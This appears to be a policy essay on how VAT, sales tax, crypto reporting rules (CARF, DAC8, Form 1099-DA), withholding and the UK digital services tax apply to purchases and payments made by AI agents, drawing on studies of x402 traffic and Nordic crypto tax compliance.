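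The EU regime covers imported goods worth up to €150, goods of any value that sellers established outside the EU sell to consumers inside it, and electronically supplied services. A German shop that sells a laptop to a Portuguese family through a marketplace therefore owes the VAT itself.

American marketplace facilitator laws reach further and cover domestic sellers as well as foreign ones. Every state with a sales tax has such a law. These laws generally make a platform collect the tax if it gives sellers a place to offer products and also, directly or through another company, takes the buyer's money and passes it to the seller. The duty usually starts once the platform's sales in a state pass a threshold, often $100,000 or 200 transactions a year.

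EU law treats a service as electronically supplied only if it is essentially automated. The agent's translation probably meets that test, but one that a human writes and sends by email does not. EU law also presumes that a marketplace for electronically supplied services is the seller, and a marketplace that authorises the payment can't rebut this. On a job priced at €5 including VAT for a consumer in Lisbon, where the rate is 23%, it would owe about €0.93. The marketplace could therefore owe VAT on a job because software did it, and for the same reason have no duty to report the translator's income from it.

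### Assistants that complete the purchase

Suppose a woman in Lisbon asks an AI assistant to find headphones, and it finds an €80 pair sold by a Chinese company that keeps its stock in Poland. The price includes €14.96 of Portuguese VAT, and the question is who has to pay it to the state.

If an AI assistant shows a customer a link and she buys on a Chinese company's own website, that company owes the VAT. If she buys inside the assistant, which confirms the order, takes the payment and sends the details to the seller, Bal thinks the assistant's operator is likely to be the deemed supplier. EU law considers whether an operator helps to set the terms of the sale, authorise the payment, or arrange the order or delivery, and this operator does at least one of these. Describing the product as a personal assistant makes no difference.

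Briselius (2025), in *AI agents as Intermediaries*, a master's thesis at Lund University, agrees that the operator facilitates the sale but finds it contested whether the operator could rely on the exclusions. To do so, the operator would have to show that it took no part in the terms, the payment or the order. A broad reading of the exclusions might exempt an operator that only passes on the buyer's choice and lets the shop charge the card, but a narrow reading would not. The thesis also concludes that an older rule, which treats anyone who sells in their own name for somebody else as the supplier, does not apply because the shop remains visibly the seller.

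Bal's conclusion seems more likely to be right where the operator handles the money, because authorising the payment is one of the activities that EU law names. It is more doubtful if the assistant only transmits the order. Until a court or the legislature decides, the operator and the Chinese company could each plausibly claim that the other owes the €14.96.

American courts have already judged platforms by what they do rather than how they describe themselves. Thomson Reuters reports two 2026 decisions about sales made before marketplace facilitator laws existed. A Wisconsin appeals court held that the ticket platform StubHub owed more than $17 million in tax, penalties and interest for 2008 to 2013. StubHub charged the buyers, kept its fee, paid the ticket holders and was the only company the buyers dealt with. South Carolina's Supreme Court held 3–2 that Amazon owed more than $12 million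 for the first quarter of 2016, because no sale on its site could happen without Amazon.

The South Carolina court also said this liability does not extend to banks, card companies, delivery firms and advertisers, whose services may help with a sale but are incidental to it. Under this test, an assistant that recommends a shop looks like an advertiser, while one that controls the listing, the order and the money looks like Amazon.

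Many assistants work in a third way, by filling in the shop's ordinary web pages with the buyer's details and card. Forter's figures suggest that this is how most agents' orders reached shops in November 2026. Bal does not discuss it separately, but the same tests give at least a rough answer:

| | Buyer completes the purchase inside the assistant | Assistant fills in the shop's own pages | Assistant sends the buyer to the shop |
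|---|---|---|---|
| DAC7 report on the seller | Probably required, if sellers have signed up with the operator | Probably not required | Not required |
| EU VAT on a non-EU seller's goods | Operator likely owes it (Bal); contested (Briselius) | Unclear, because the assistant takes part in the order | Shop owes it |
| US sales tax | Operator likely collects it, if it handles the payment | Shop probably collects it | Shop collects it |

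The shop is usually still responsible for the tax in the last two columns, so no tax is lost if the shop is honest and within the authority's reach. Tax can go unpaid when the shop is the kind of distant seller that led governments to make platforms liable. An assistant is good at finding such sellers because they are often the cheapest, which may be partly because they don't charge VAT.

The rules also give operators a reason to send buyers to the shop to pay. An operator that took payment for $500 million of American orders a year, at an average sales tax of 8%, would have to collect $40 million in tax and answer for any mistakes. Sending buyers to the shop avoids that duty, even if the operator still earns a commission on every sale. Briselius points out that the operator may know at least as much about the transaction as a marketplace does. A law could therefore make operators liable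 for the tax if they earn a commission on completed sales, whoever takes the payment. It would also cover price-comparison websites, so it would need a high threshold.

### Revenue from platforms

Platforms have collected large amounts of tax in this way. In 2024, EU member states received more than €33 billion of VAT through the EU's one-stop systems for online sales, though that includes tax that sellers paid themselves and some that member states would have collected under the old rules. American states collected about $30 billion in sales tax from out-of-state online sellers and marketplaces in 2021, according to the GAO. The effect of platform liability is clearest for imports into the EU. In the first six months after the EU changed its rules in July 2021, eight large companies accounted for about 91% of the transactions in the system for low-value imports. A tax authority can audit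 eight companies far more easily than the many thousands of traders who sell through them.

Airbnb provides better evidence on how much tax goes unpaid without such a duty. In many American cities, hosts owed local accommodation taxes that officials could hardly enforce, until Airbnb agreed to add the taxes to guests' bills. If hosts had already been paying, these agreements should have changed prices very little. From the actual price change, Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay calculated in *Inferring Tax Compliance from Pass-Through* (2021) that hosts had paid the tax on at most 24% of bookings. Owners of agents that sell to private customers may be no more likely to pay than those hosts were, since both are hard for inspectors to find.

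Governments continue to extend platforms' liability. By 2030, EU platforms for short-term rentals and passenger transport will become deemed suppliers when the host or driver does not charge VAT. On 9 November 2026, EU governments agreed further measures to improve VAT collection on online sales into the EU (Council of the EU, *Taxation*, 2026).

### Withholding tax on sellers' income

Making platforms liable for VAT does not ensure that sellers pay income tax. The headphone seller's customers pay their VAT through the assistant, but the seller may still not declare the profit. A platform could collect some of this tax by withholding it, as an employer does.

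Some firms must withhold tax because their workers are employees. Tax Notes International reported in May 2026 that a Finnish court had ordered a food delivery firm to withhold tax from its couriers' pay. This basis for withholding does not fit AI agents, because software cannot be an employee and its principal usually does none of the work itself.

Other countries make platforms withhold tax from independent sellers. India requires online marketplaces to withhold 0.1% of a seller's gross sales, or 5% if the seller has not given a tax number. Mexico sets low rates for most sellers on platforms and 20% for individuals who do not provide a tax number. Sellers deduct the withheld amount from their final tax bill. On the translator's €25,000 of marketplace sales, India's normal rate would produce €25, its higher rate €1,250, and Mexico's higher rate €5,000. The difference gives the owner of an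 anonymous agent a good reason to identify themselves, and the state keeps the withheld tax if they don't.

*Taxation, Information, and Withholding* (Brockmeyer and Hernandez, 2016) suggests that withholding can raise revenue even when the tax authority already has the information. The study found that doubling the share of sales tax that card companies withheld in Costa Rica increased affected firms' tax payments by about a third. The tax that firms owed had not changed, but many did not reclaim the withheld money, so some of the gain may have come from overpayment.

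Withholding from gross sales, like a turnover tax, falls hardest on sellers with high costs. At 5%, it would take the battery reseller's entire €2,000 profit on €40,000 of sales, though the reseller could later claim a refund. The same would often happen to agents that buy and resell on thin margins. A low rate for identified sellers limits the harm.

Platforms based abroad may also refuse to comply. In 2017, Italy began requiring platforms that handle rent payments to withhold 21% of hosts' income from short lets. Airbnb challenged the law, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld the duty to withhold in December 2022. A year later, Airbnb agreed to pay €576 million for 2017 to 2021 because it had a valuable business in Italy to protect. A small marketplace for agents, with no staff or assets in the country, would have less to lose, and its sellers could move to another marketplace within minutes.

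## Payments that no intermediary reports

Even if the marketplace and the card processor report all the translator's other sales, nobody can report the €5,000 that customers' agents pay in stablecoins to the translator's self-custody wallet.

### One payment between two wallets

Suppose the agent spends some of that money on proofreading, and pays another principal's agent $5 over x402. It pays in USDC, a stablecoin worth one dollar that the American company Circle issues. The payment takes five steps:

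1. The translator's agent asks for the job. The proofreader's server replies with the web's status code 402 ("Payment Required"), a price of 5 USDC and the address of a wallet.
2. The translator's agent signs an authorisation to move 5 USDC from its own wallet to that address.
3. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
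4. The USDC program on the blockchain changes the two balances and records the transfer.
5. The proofreader's agent sends back the corrected text.

Anyone can look up the two addresses, the amount and the time, even in ten years, but the blockchain does not record the owners' names, TINs or countries, or what the $5 bought. It also does not show that this was an x402 payment. The request in step 1 passes only between the two computers, so the payment looks like any other USDC transfer authorised by signature, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out. Nor does the record show whether the payment came from an agent or a simple script on a timer.

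A few known companies take part in these payments. Circle can freeze the USDC in any wallet, but it knows the names only of customers who buy coins from it or redeem them directly. The facilitator may learn which web service the payment was for, though it needs neither party's name. A cryptocurrency exchange usually knows the most because it has checked its customers' passports. Most wallets get their first coins from an exchange or eventually send coins back to one. In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million x402 payments, almost all to themselves, and then stopped within two seconds of each other. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced the wallets' first funds to the exchanges Binance and Gate. An authority with a legal order could ask those exchanges who made the withdrawals.

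Newer protocols record fewer individual payments on the blockchain. Under the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payment companies Stripe and Tempo built, an agent can authorise a spending limit once and then make many tiny payments without a blockchain transaction for each, according to Dune. An inspector may then see one total where x402 would have shown 500 separate payments.

### How much of the traffic is real

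Noah Hodge of the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs found 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million, with 99.6% of the money in USDC (*Who's Actually Paying?*, 2026). But people can inflate these totals very cheaply, because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the 136.7 million payments they counted on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026 cost about $356,000 in fees, or about a quarter of a cent each.

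They sorted those payments, worth $44.1 million, by tracing the money into and out of each wallet. They treated wallets as a linked group if their first coins came from the same unusual source.

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or round a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
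| To a wallet outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Only $187,861 demonstrably reached an outside seller listed in the main x402 catalogue. The real figure could be far higher, since private services need not be listed. The middle row may also include some genuine trade, because a company that runs wallets for many clients can fund them all from one account.

Other analysts filter out less. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, written with the data firm Artemis, puts the total at $15.0 million by April 2026 after removing test payments and money sent in circles. Four Pillars, also citing Artemis, reports that the artificial share has fallen from around 90% in the protocol's early days to between 20% and 30%. The analysts probably disagree because they treat payments within linked groups differently.

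Real payments need not come from agents either. After removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten customers, Hodge was left with $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or $154,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents, depending on the test. The stricter test may undercount, since it can leave out an agent that buys repeatedly from one service. But even if all $1.9 million were profit taxed at 30%, the tax would be less than $600,000 worldwide, so only expected growth could justify an expensive remedy.

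Artificial traffic could also mislead an inspector into taxing income that does not exist. In lnpay, the largest linked group that Ling and colleagues found, one funder put identical sums into 337 wallets. These wallets made 31.6 million payments totalling $415,765 to a central wallet, which returned 98% of the money to the funder. Someone who added up the central wallet's receipts would count $415,765 in sales, although only about $6,900 left the group. Tracing where the wallets' money came from and where it went could also expose a principal whose agents pay each other for work that nobody does, provided the inspector does not mistake a wallet company's clients for a single owner.

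### The rules that come closest

The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) applies to businesses that exchange customers' cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other cryptocurrency, or the reverse. These businesses collect each customer's name, address, country of tax residence and TIN. Once a year they report total purchases, sales and transfers in and out for each coin to the tax authority, which passes the report to the customer's home country. Businesses in the first participating countries began collecting data in January 2026. According to Analytics Insight's *Privacy Concerns Rise as CARF Expands Crypto Tax Oversight Rules*, 48 jurisdictions plan to make their first exchanges by 2027. The United States was not due to start until 2029, which is a large gap for agents' payments because American wallets made 88.1% of the x402 payments for the use of AI models, according to Chainalysis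 figures reported by FintecDaily.

DAC8 puts these rules into EU law, also from January 2026, and member states must exchange the first reports by the end of September 2027. Providers must block customers who will not supply their tax details, which S&P Global (2025) says could cause operational problems.

In the United States, brokers report customers' sales of cryptocurrency to the IRS on Form 1099-DA. The first forms, filed in early 2026, covered sales in 2025. From the 2026 tax year, brokers must also report what the customer paid for many of the coins. But a broker can report a customer's stablecoin sales as one total, and can leave them out if they come to $10,000 or less in a year.

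In December 2024 the US Treasury extended the form to websites and apps people use to trade on decentralised exchanges, which are programs that swap coins without a company holding the money. Congress repealed the rule before it took effect, and President Trump signed the repeal in April 2025. The Treasury cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorises it. CARF goes further here, because it can apply to whoever controls a decentralised exchange, if anyone does.

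| What the agent or principal does | CARF and DAC8 | Form 1099-DA |
|---|---|---|
| Pays from one self-custody wallet to another | No report | No report |
| Pays an outside wallet from an account at an exchange | Exchange reports a yearly total of transfers out | Usually no report |
| Sells stablecoins for ordinary money at an exchange | Exchange reports the total with a TIN | Broker reports, except for small stablecoin totals |
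| Swaps coins on a decentralised exchange | Report only if somebody controls the exchange | No report since the repeal |

A facilitator probably has no duty to report under any of these rules, because it passes on a payment without exchanging anything. CARF has a category for payments for goods and services, but it starts at $50,000 per payment.

If the translator's €5,000 is reported at all, it will therefore probably be under the third row of the table, and the report may be incomplete. If the agent pays its €3,000 proofreading bill from the same wallet, only €2,000 is left to sell at the exchange. The tax authority would then learn that the translator sold €2,000 of a coin whose price never moves, which looks like an investment with no gain. An inspector would have to ask where the coins came from. Human traders mostly need ordinary money for expenses such as rent, so they tend to sell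 their coins through an exchange eventually. An agent can spend its coins directly on computing, data and other agents' work, and the more it can buy this way, the less any exchange will have to report.

Chainalysis estimated that taxable activity on six large blockchains totalled at least $457 billion in 2025, and that CARF covered only 14% of it, according to The Block's *Chainalysis says global crypto taxable activity topped $457 billion in 2025* (2026). The rest included payments, transfers between individuals and trades on decentralised exchanges. The estimate leaves out trades inside ordinary exchanges, where most cryptocurrency trading happens and CARF works best. The 14% figure therefore greatly understates CARF's coverage of all cryptocurrency income, though it may overstate coverage of agents that pay each other from their own wallets.

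### Undeclared cryptocurrency in Norway

Evidence from Norway shows that a tax authority can have traders' names and transactions and still receive very few honest returns. Since 2019, Norway's tax authority has obtained complete trading records from the country's cryptocurrency exchanges, which check every customer's official identity. Meling, Mogstad and Vestre (2024), in *Crypto Tax Evasion*, linked these records to individual tax returns for 2018 to 2021. They also used a national survey of cryptocurrency ownership, because most owners traded outside those exchanges.

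The study found that 88% of owners had not declared their holdings. The figure was 80% among customers of the Norwegian exchanges, whose trades the tax authority could see. In Denmark, by contrast, people left out only 0.3% of the income that third parties reported.

The difference is partly in what the two studies count. Norwegians must declare their cryptocurrency even if they owe no tax on it, and many of those who failed to declare owed none. The average tax evaded across the whole group was between $200 and $1,087. The penalty was only 20% of the tax, so by the detection formula, a purely selfish owner who did owe tax would declare only if the chance of being caught was above 83%. The tax authority filled in wages and bank interest on the return in advance, but owners had to enter their cryptocurrency themselves and could reasonably suspect that nobody would compare their figures with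 the exchanges' records.

An agent's principal could be in a similar position. If a wallet company reports €5,000 of receipts to the tax authority but the box for that income on the translator's return is still empty, much of the benefit of reporting may be lost. Once the report included a TIN, it would take the authority little work to fill in the box in advance.

The study also tested reminder letters, which are cheaper than audits. In 2020 the tax authority wrote to people who had once declared cryptocurrency and then stopped, reminding them that it was taxable. The letters raised the share who declared by 25 percentage points and brought in just enough tax to cover their cost. Audits would have paid for themselves only if the authority had aimed them at a very narrow group. The sums at stake for most small agents would be similar, so automatic letters make sense for them in place of most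 inspections.

More than 73,000 people in Norway declared cryptocurrency holdings for 2024, 30% more than the year before, according to Digital Watch's *Norway sees surge in cryptocurrency tax declarations*. But Boas and Barake note in their study of Denmark that an update of the Norwegian study still finds very high rates of non-declaration up to 2024.

### Where the money went

Denmark's experience is more worrying for anyone designing rules for agents, because it shows people changing where they trade. In January 2019 the Danish tax authority ordered the country's exchanges to hand over their customers' transactions, but it could not compel exchanges abroad to do the same. In *Enforcing Taxes on Cryptocurrencies*, Boas and Barake (2024) compared investors who had used Danish exchanges before the order with investors who had used only foreign ones. They used bank transfers to and from foreign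 exchanges to identify who was trading there.

By 2020 the order had roughly doubled the gains that customers of Danish exchanges declared, relative to 2017. The increase amounted to only about a quarter of the gains they had probably made, because they had declared so little before. More than 90% of people who sold cryptocurrency on Danish exchanges still declared neither a gain nor a loss.

Some of these investors also moved trading to foreign exchanges. Among those who already used both Danish and foreign exchanges, activity abroad rose by the equivalent of 32.7% of their earlier Danish activity. If nobody else moved, the shift would be 3.7% of all earlier activity on Danish exchanges, so the figure for the whole market lies between 3.7% and 32.7%. The move abroad was visible within two quarters, but the rise in declared gains was not statistically clear until 2020.

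Boas and Barake treat 32.7% as an upper bound because these investors already had a foreign account and could switch easily. Agents are far more like those investors than like the average Dane. An agent can hold wallets on three blockchains from its first day and choose among them for every payment, so 32.7% could be a low estimate for principals who want to hide income. The Danish investors' bank transfers also left a trail, which the authority began to use in November 2020, whereas agents that spend their coins directly would leave none.

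Studies of offshore bank accounts suggest the same thing, though they mostly cover wealthier people and slower decisions. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) examined the treaties that tax havens signed from 2009 under G20 pressure. The treaties let a tax authority request information about a named suspect. After a country signed one with a haven, its residents' deposits there fell by about 11%, but much of the money moved to havens that had signed fewer treaties.

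Automatic exchange, under which banks report every foreign customer each year, had more effect. O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer (2019), in *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres*, associated it with a 22% fall in foreigners' deposits in those centres. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*, found signs that some deposits had moved to the United States, which had not joined. All three studies used country-level statistics, not data on individual account holders, so they cannot show how much of the missing money owners declared and how much they moved into property or shell companies.

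Bank depositors avoided reporting by moving their money to a country that had not joined the reporting system. An agent can also avoid it by changing coins, protocols or blockchains without leaving its country. A reporting rule that names x402 or USDC could therefore become much less useful soon after it took effect, even if every country adopted it.

### Checking identity before an agent can pay

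Governments could require an identity check before an agent gets an account. This is easy where a company holds the agent's money, since exchanges and banks already check their customers' identities and would only need to record which agents act for each customer. It does not work for a self-custody wallet, because there is no company to do the check. Hadfield and colleagues consider extending such checks across the economy, but expect them to be onerous and hard to apply evenly.

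The EU already requires some checks on transfers between the two kinds of wallet. A cryptocurrency business that sends more than €1,000 to its own customer's self-custody wallet, or receives more than that from it, must verify that the customer controls the wallet. An agent's payments would rarely reach that amount. Hodge points out that they are too small for almost every control based on value and too numerous for almost every one based on counting.

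A threshold for a wallet's yearly total would suit agents better. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that roughly 4,000 wallets do about 90% of the spending once analysts have removed artificial traffic. Identifying the owners of 4,000 wallets is manageable. Ling and colleagues counted almost 492,000 paying wallets on Base alone, and checking them all would make no sense for an average of $90 each. An agent could get around a yearly threshold by splitting its money among many wallets for free, so whoever did the checks would have to group wallets by their source of funds.

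### Duties on stablecoin issuers

Since nearly all x402 money is in USDC, a duty on Circle, which issues USDC, would cover nearly all of it. The GENIUS Act, a stablecoin law that the US Congress passed in July 2025, already requires issuers to be able to freeze or seize coins when lawfully ordered to. If the customer with the burnt garage won in court and knew the seller's wallet, a court could order Circle to freeze the coins in it, but the order would have to come before the man in Porto swapped them for something else.

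Freezing does not reveal who owns a wallet. A law could do so by requiring the issuer to block transfers to any wallet without a verified owner. Circle would then know every holder, and could in principle report their receipts as a bank reports interest. But it would also know every payment by millions of people who use the coin for ordinary purposes. Programs could no longer start paying in USDC within seconds and without an account, which is what makes it useful to agents. Sellers would have a strong reason to accept a rival coin, which they can add to an x402 price list in a few minutes.

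Facilitators may be better candidates for a reporting duty. Ling and colleagues found 30 of them on Base, and the largest handled 64% of the payments. Each facilitator deals directly with sellers, so it could ask them for a TIN once their receipts passed a yearly threshold. A seller could avoid this by running its own facilitator, but it would then have to pay the network fees and maintain the software, so many small sellers might prefer to provide a TIN.

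### Limits on agents and on models

Hadfield and colleagues also discuss limiting the kinds of transactions agents can make and freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They mainly worry that an agent could gather a fortune, for a criminal or on its own initiative. Such limits would help less with tax. A spending cap of €300 a month would still let the translator's agent earn €5,000, and an income cap would hurt honest businesses as much as evaders.

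They also suggest that AI companies train models to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. This would be inexpensive and would apply to every agent built on those models. It could prevent a common kind of accident, in which an agent told to find the cheapest supplier starts making stablecoin payments that its principal never considers or declares. The instruction might also serve as evidence, because a principal who gave it could hardly claim later not to have known about the wallet.

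Having models prefer regulated payment routes would do little against deliberate evasion, because the principal can instruct the model to use another route or choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Regulation also doesn't guarantee reporting. Circle is a regulated company and USDC a regulated coin, yet no one reports a USDC payment between two self-custody wallets. For tax purposes, models would have to prefer routes on which somebody files a report. For a two-cent purchase there may be no such route, since a card fee would cost more than the purchase.

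### The risk of driving agents away

Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to strict rules, that an agent shut out of ordinary finance may turn to cryptocurrencies with no identity checks, oversight or way to reverse a payment. The authority would then know less than before, and a cheated customer would be even less likely to get money back. The Danish results show that this effect is real and can happen quickly.

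Even among the investors who could switch most easily, the shift was equivalent to only a third of earlier activity, and declared gains still rose. An agent also cannot switch to another coin unless the other party accepts it. For now, almost every x402 seller wants USDC, so a moderate rule can add some burden before trade moves elsewhere. A rule that blocked every unverified wallet would soon drive trade away, because it would give honest buyers and sellers the same reason to leave as evaders.

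A rule like Germany's section 160 can instead give business customers a reason to avoid anonymous sellers. At a tax rate of 30%, an anonymous proofreader would have to be €900 cheaper to make up for the lost €3,000 deduction. Sales to families would remain the easiest to hide.

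## Lessons from administering digital services taxes

A tax authority that cannot find the owners of thousands of wallets could instead tax the large companies whose services agents use. Digital services taxes (DSTs) already work roughly like this. They tax the revenue that large digital companies earn from users in a country, so they can reach companies that owe little income tax there because they have no permanent establishment. According to TaxWatch's *Under threat* (2025), Britain and about 30 other countries have introduced DSTs over the past decade.

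### How Britain calculates the tax

Britain's digital services tax began in April 2020. Part 2 of the Finance Act 2020, *Digital services tax* (2020), applies it to social media services, internet search engines and online marketplaces. The tax does not cover shops that sell their own goods online, or streaming services. A corporate group is subject to the tax if these three activities bring in more than £500 million a year worldwide and more than £25 million of that comes from UK users. It then pays 2% of its UK revenue above the first £25 million.

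Suppose a marketplace called Polyglot, where agents sell translations, earns £900 million a year worldwide, including £85 million from UK users. It pays no digital services tax on the first £25 million and 2% on the other £60 million, or £1.2 million. These figures count Polyglot's own fees and advertising income but not the price of the translations.

The law includes a second formula to keep the tax from taking a low-margin company's whole profit. The company may replace the 2% rate with 0.8 times its operating margin, which is its operating profit as a share of revenue. This lowers the tax whenever the margin is below 2.5%, since 0.8 × 2.5% is 2%. With a margin of 1%, Polyglot would owe 0.8 × 1% × £60 million, or £480,000, and with a loss it would owe nothing.

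The difficult part is deciding which revenue comes from UK users. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), publishes its approach in an online manual. Under the manual page *DST27000*, a marketplace must count its whole fee for a sale if either the buyer or the seller is a UK user. In the page's example, a British buyer pays the marketplace £20 for delivery of a table, the foreign seller pays it £30 in commission, and all £50 is UK revenue. Under *DST26000*, advertising revenue depends on whether the viewer is a UK user, wherever the advertiser is, and a company that shows one campaign in many countries has to split the revenue on a "just and reasonable" basis.

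### What HMRC collected and how it checked

The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reported in its *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* (2022) that HMRC spent £6.3 million on setting up the UK's digital services tax, £1.5 million less than budgeted, and assigned an average of 8.4 full-time staff to the project. For the first year, 18 groups paid £358 million, 30% more than the forecast of £275 million, and five of them paid 90% of the total.

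HMRC's forecast was much less accurate for individual companies than for the total. Of the 20 groups it expected to pay, 11 paid nothing, and half of the 18 that did pay were groups it had not expected to. One group paid almost five times what HMRC had forecast. The pandemic explains much of this, because it reduced the use of travel sites and increased the use of shopping sites. Still, HMRC could not predict from outside which groups would owe the tax, even though the likely taxpayers included some of the best-known companies in the world.

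HMRC reviewed 101 groups and 216 online services to see which fell within the UK's digital services tax (DST). In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), its chief executive, Jim Harra, said of the largest payers, "We effectively man-mark them." Each has a compliance manager who knows its tax department and appetite for risk, and a small team of DST specialists examines the calculations. Many companies approached HMRC in advance to agree on a method for identifying British users. But the National Audit Office found that by late 2022 HMRC had not audited the data behind any return. It had issued only two penalties, each of £100 for late filing.

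In April 2023 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that nobody yet knew how much tax the companies should have paid, and it feared that they would use their "huge resources and expertise" to avoid the tax if it lasted longer than planned (City A.M.'s *Tech companies may try to dodge digital tax*). The committee also thought HMRC was neglecting the tax's design and possible avoidance because the tax was meant to be temporary (IFC Review's *HMRC failing to scrutinise potential tax avoidance by big tech*). It wanted a robust procedure for dealing with companies that refuse to cooperate (Tax Journal's *HMRC should prepare for DST extension says PAC*).

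The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) gives a more favourable account. HMRC had found no avoidance or fraud, most errors had happened despite reasonable care, and companies had promptly paid all the tax that HMRC identified. Receipts more than doubled in three years:

| Financial year | DST receipts |
|---|---|
| 2021–22 | £380 million |
| 2022–23 | £576 million |
| 2023–24 | £678 million |
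| 2024–25 | £808 million |

The official revenue forecast for the UK's digital services tax in 2025–26 was £900 million. The number of taxpayers has stayed very small. Figures TaxWatch obtained under freedom of information law show that 51 groups were within the tax in 2023–24, 25 of which paid any tax.

The clean record is less reassuring if HMRC did not look hard for evasion. The review reports that HMRC opened enquiries where necessary but does not give the number. It also contains no estimate of unpaid DST, although the National Audit Office had asked for one three years earlier. Still, there are reasons to think large-scale cheating is rare. The tax is charged on revenue, which a company cannot reduce by inventing costs. HMRC also judged that a famous company would lose more from a scandal than it could gain from evading a 2% tax, and many of its employees would know the true figures.

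Neither restraint applies to the man in Porto, who has no reputation to lose and no employees. Even among larger businesses, HMRC has had little practice with the harder cases, those with no presence in Britain. Only 15 of the 101 groups it first reviewed were in that position, and nine of those turned out to be outside the tax's scope. Before the law was final, officials discussed blocking the websites of companies that would not engage, or making foreign companies pay a deposit before they could serve British users, but decided that they needed neither measure.

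### Deciding where a user is

*Digital services tax* counts a user as a UK user if it is "reasonable to assume" that they are normally in the United Kingdom or, if the user is not an individual, that it is established there. HMRC's *DST32000* explains that the company decides whether this is more likely than not, using the information it already has, and need not collect any more.

HMRC's *DST33000* lists the usual evidence of a user's location, including delivery addresses, payment details and IP addresses, which show roughly where a device connects to the internet. No type of evidence automatically outranks another. In one example, somebody with a billing and delivery address in Runcorn, England, orders a bottle of wine from an IP address in Lesotho. The buyer counts as a UK user because the billing and delivery addresses are better evidence of where the buyer normally lives. But a spa-booking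 site that records only IP addresses may rely on those alone.

An authority can test such judgements without examining every user. The National Audit Office suggested comparing a group's return with its contracts, internal management figures and data on UK internet traffic. HMRC could also check a sample of 1,000 accounts that Polyglot counts as foreign for British delivery addresses or bank cards. If 30 had either, Polyglot would probably be misclassifying about 3% of the accounts it counts as foreign, and HMRC could ask it to correct its method instead of the individual accounts.

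France introduced its DST in 2019 at a rate of 3%, with thresholds of €750 million in worldwide revenue and €25 million in France. A marketplace's taxable revenue is its worldwide revenue multiplied by the share of its transactions that involve a user in France, with no allowance. If Polyglot earned €1 billion and 8% of its sales involved someone in France, it would owe 3% of €80 million, or €2.4 million. French law treats users as being in France if they visit the site on a device located there. A Parisian who orders while staying at a hotel in Rome is therefore outside the French tax for that order, whereas the British rule depends on where the person normally lives.

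### When the visitor is an agent on a foreign server

Suppose a woman in Leeds has an agent that runs on a rented server in Finland and buys through Polyglot. If it orders a printed book, the delivery address makes her a UK user, as it did for the wine drinker in Runcorn. If it buys a €5 translation with her British card, the card should be enough to show that she is a UK user. If it pays from a self-custody wallet, Polyglot may have only a Finnish IP address and could reasonably conclude that she is Finnish. Polyglot could just as easily mistake a Brazilian for a UK user if the Brazilian's agent ran on a London server.

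The French rule seems even less suited to agents. If the server counts as the device, a Parisian whose agent runs in Finland falls outside the French tax, even when the marketplace has a Paris delivery address. One could argue that the device is the phone the Parisian used to instruct the agent, but the marketplace does not observe that phone.

Polyglot also has to decide who its user is. HMRC's *DST31000* defines a user as anyone who uses the service, including companies and "any other type of arrangement", regardless of legal form. Read literally, that might include software, but the woman in Leeds is a much better candidate because it makes little sense to ask where a piece of software is established. *DST31200* supports this by analogy. When one marketplace sells through another, HMRC generally looks past the intermediaries to the actual buyers and sellers. A holidaymaker who books a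 flight on a travel site is therefore a user of both that site and the booking system behind it.

Identifying the user is harder if an Irish agent host buys translations in its own name and passes them on to clients in Leeds. Between businesses, HMRC normally accepts the company that signs the contract as the user and does not require a search for the final consumer, so the user would be Irish. HMRC reserves the right to challenge purchases booked through particular companies in a group to avoid the tax, but a host that buys this way for ordinary commercial reasons is not obviously doing that.

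Advertising revenue counts as British when a UK user views or "otherwise consumes" the advert, a test that is hard to apply when an agent does the viewing. An agent that compares 40 shops may read hundreds of adverts that its principal never sees. If a paid listing changes what the agent buys, the principal has arguably consumed the advert through the agent. However, many advertisers refuse to pay for views by software, in which case there is no revenue to tax.

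These mistakes lose little DST revenue. If agents caused marketplaces to treat £10 million of British fees as foreign, Britain would lose at most £200,000. The same confusion would lose far more VAT, because VAT applies to the full price. If the fees were 10% of the price, the sales would be worth £100 million and the VAT at 20% would be £20 million. A delegation credential could prevent much of this confusion by proving which country the principal lives in without naming them. Marketplaces would have to ask for the credential, which the DST rules do not currently require.

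### Whether an AI assistant is a search engine or a marketplace

The Finance Act does not define "search engine", except to exclude a site's internal search box. HMRC's *DST16200* therefore relies on the ordinary meaning, which it describes as a service whose "core purpose" is to let people search for webpages or information across the internet. It says results usually appear as a list of links "or other information" in order of relevance. The page does not mention AI assistants, but an assistant that searches the web and answers with sources fits the description fairly well, while one that people use mainly to write letters and computer code does not, even if it sometimes looks something up.

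HMRC tests each of a group's online services separately, according to its *DST12200*, so a company's separate AI search product could be subject to the tax even if its general chatbot is not. An AI summary at the top of an ordinary search page is probably part of the search engine, in which case adverts beside it would be taxable like any others.

Many assistants use another company's search technology. HMRC's *DST16600* says that the company providing the search engine typically performs the search, and that the site displaying the results is passive. In HMRC's example, the search company also controls the advertising contracts, so the same company performs the search and earns the revenue. An assistant is hardly passive, since it chooses the queries, reads the results and writes the answer, and its operator may keep all the subscription and advertising revenue. The operator could cite HMRC's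 example to argue that the search supplier is the search engine, even though the supplier earns only a small fee from the operator. If that argument succeeded, most of the revenue would escape the tax.

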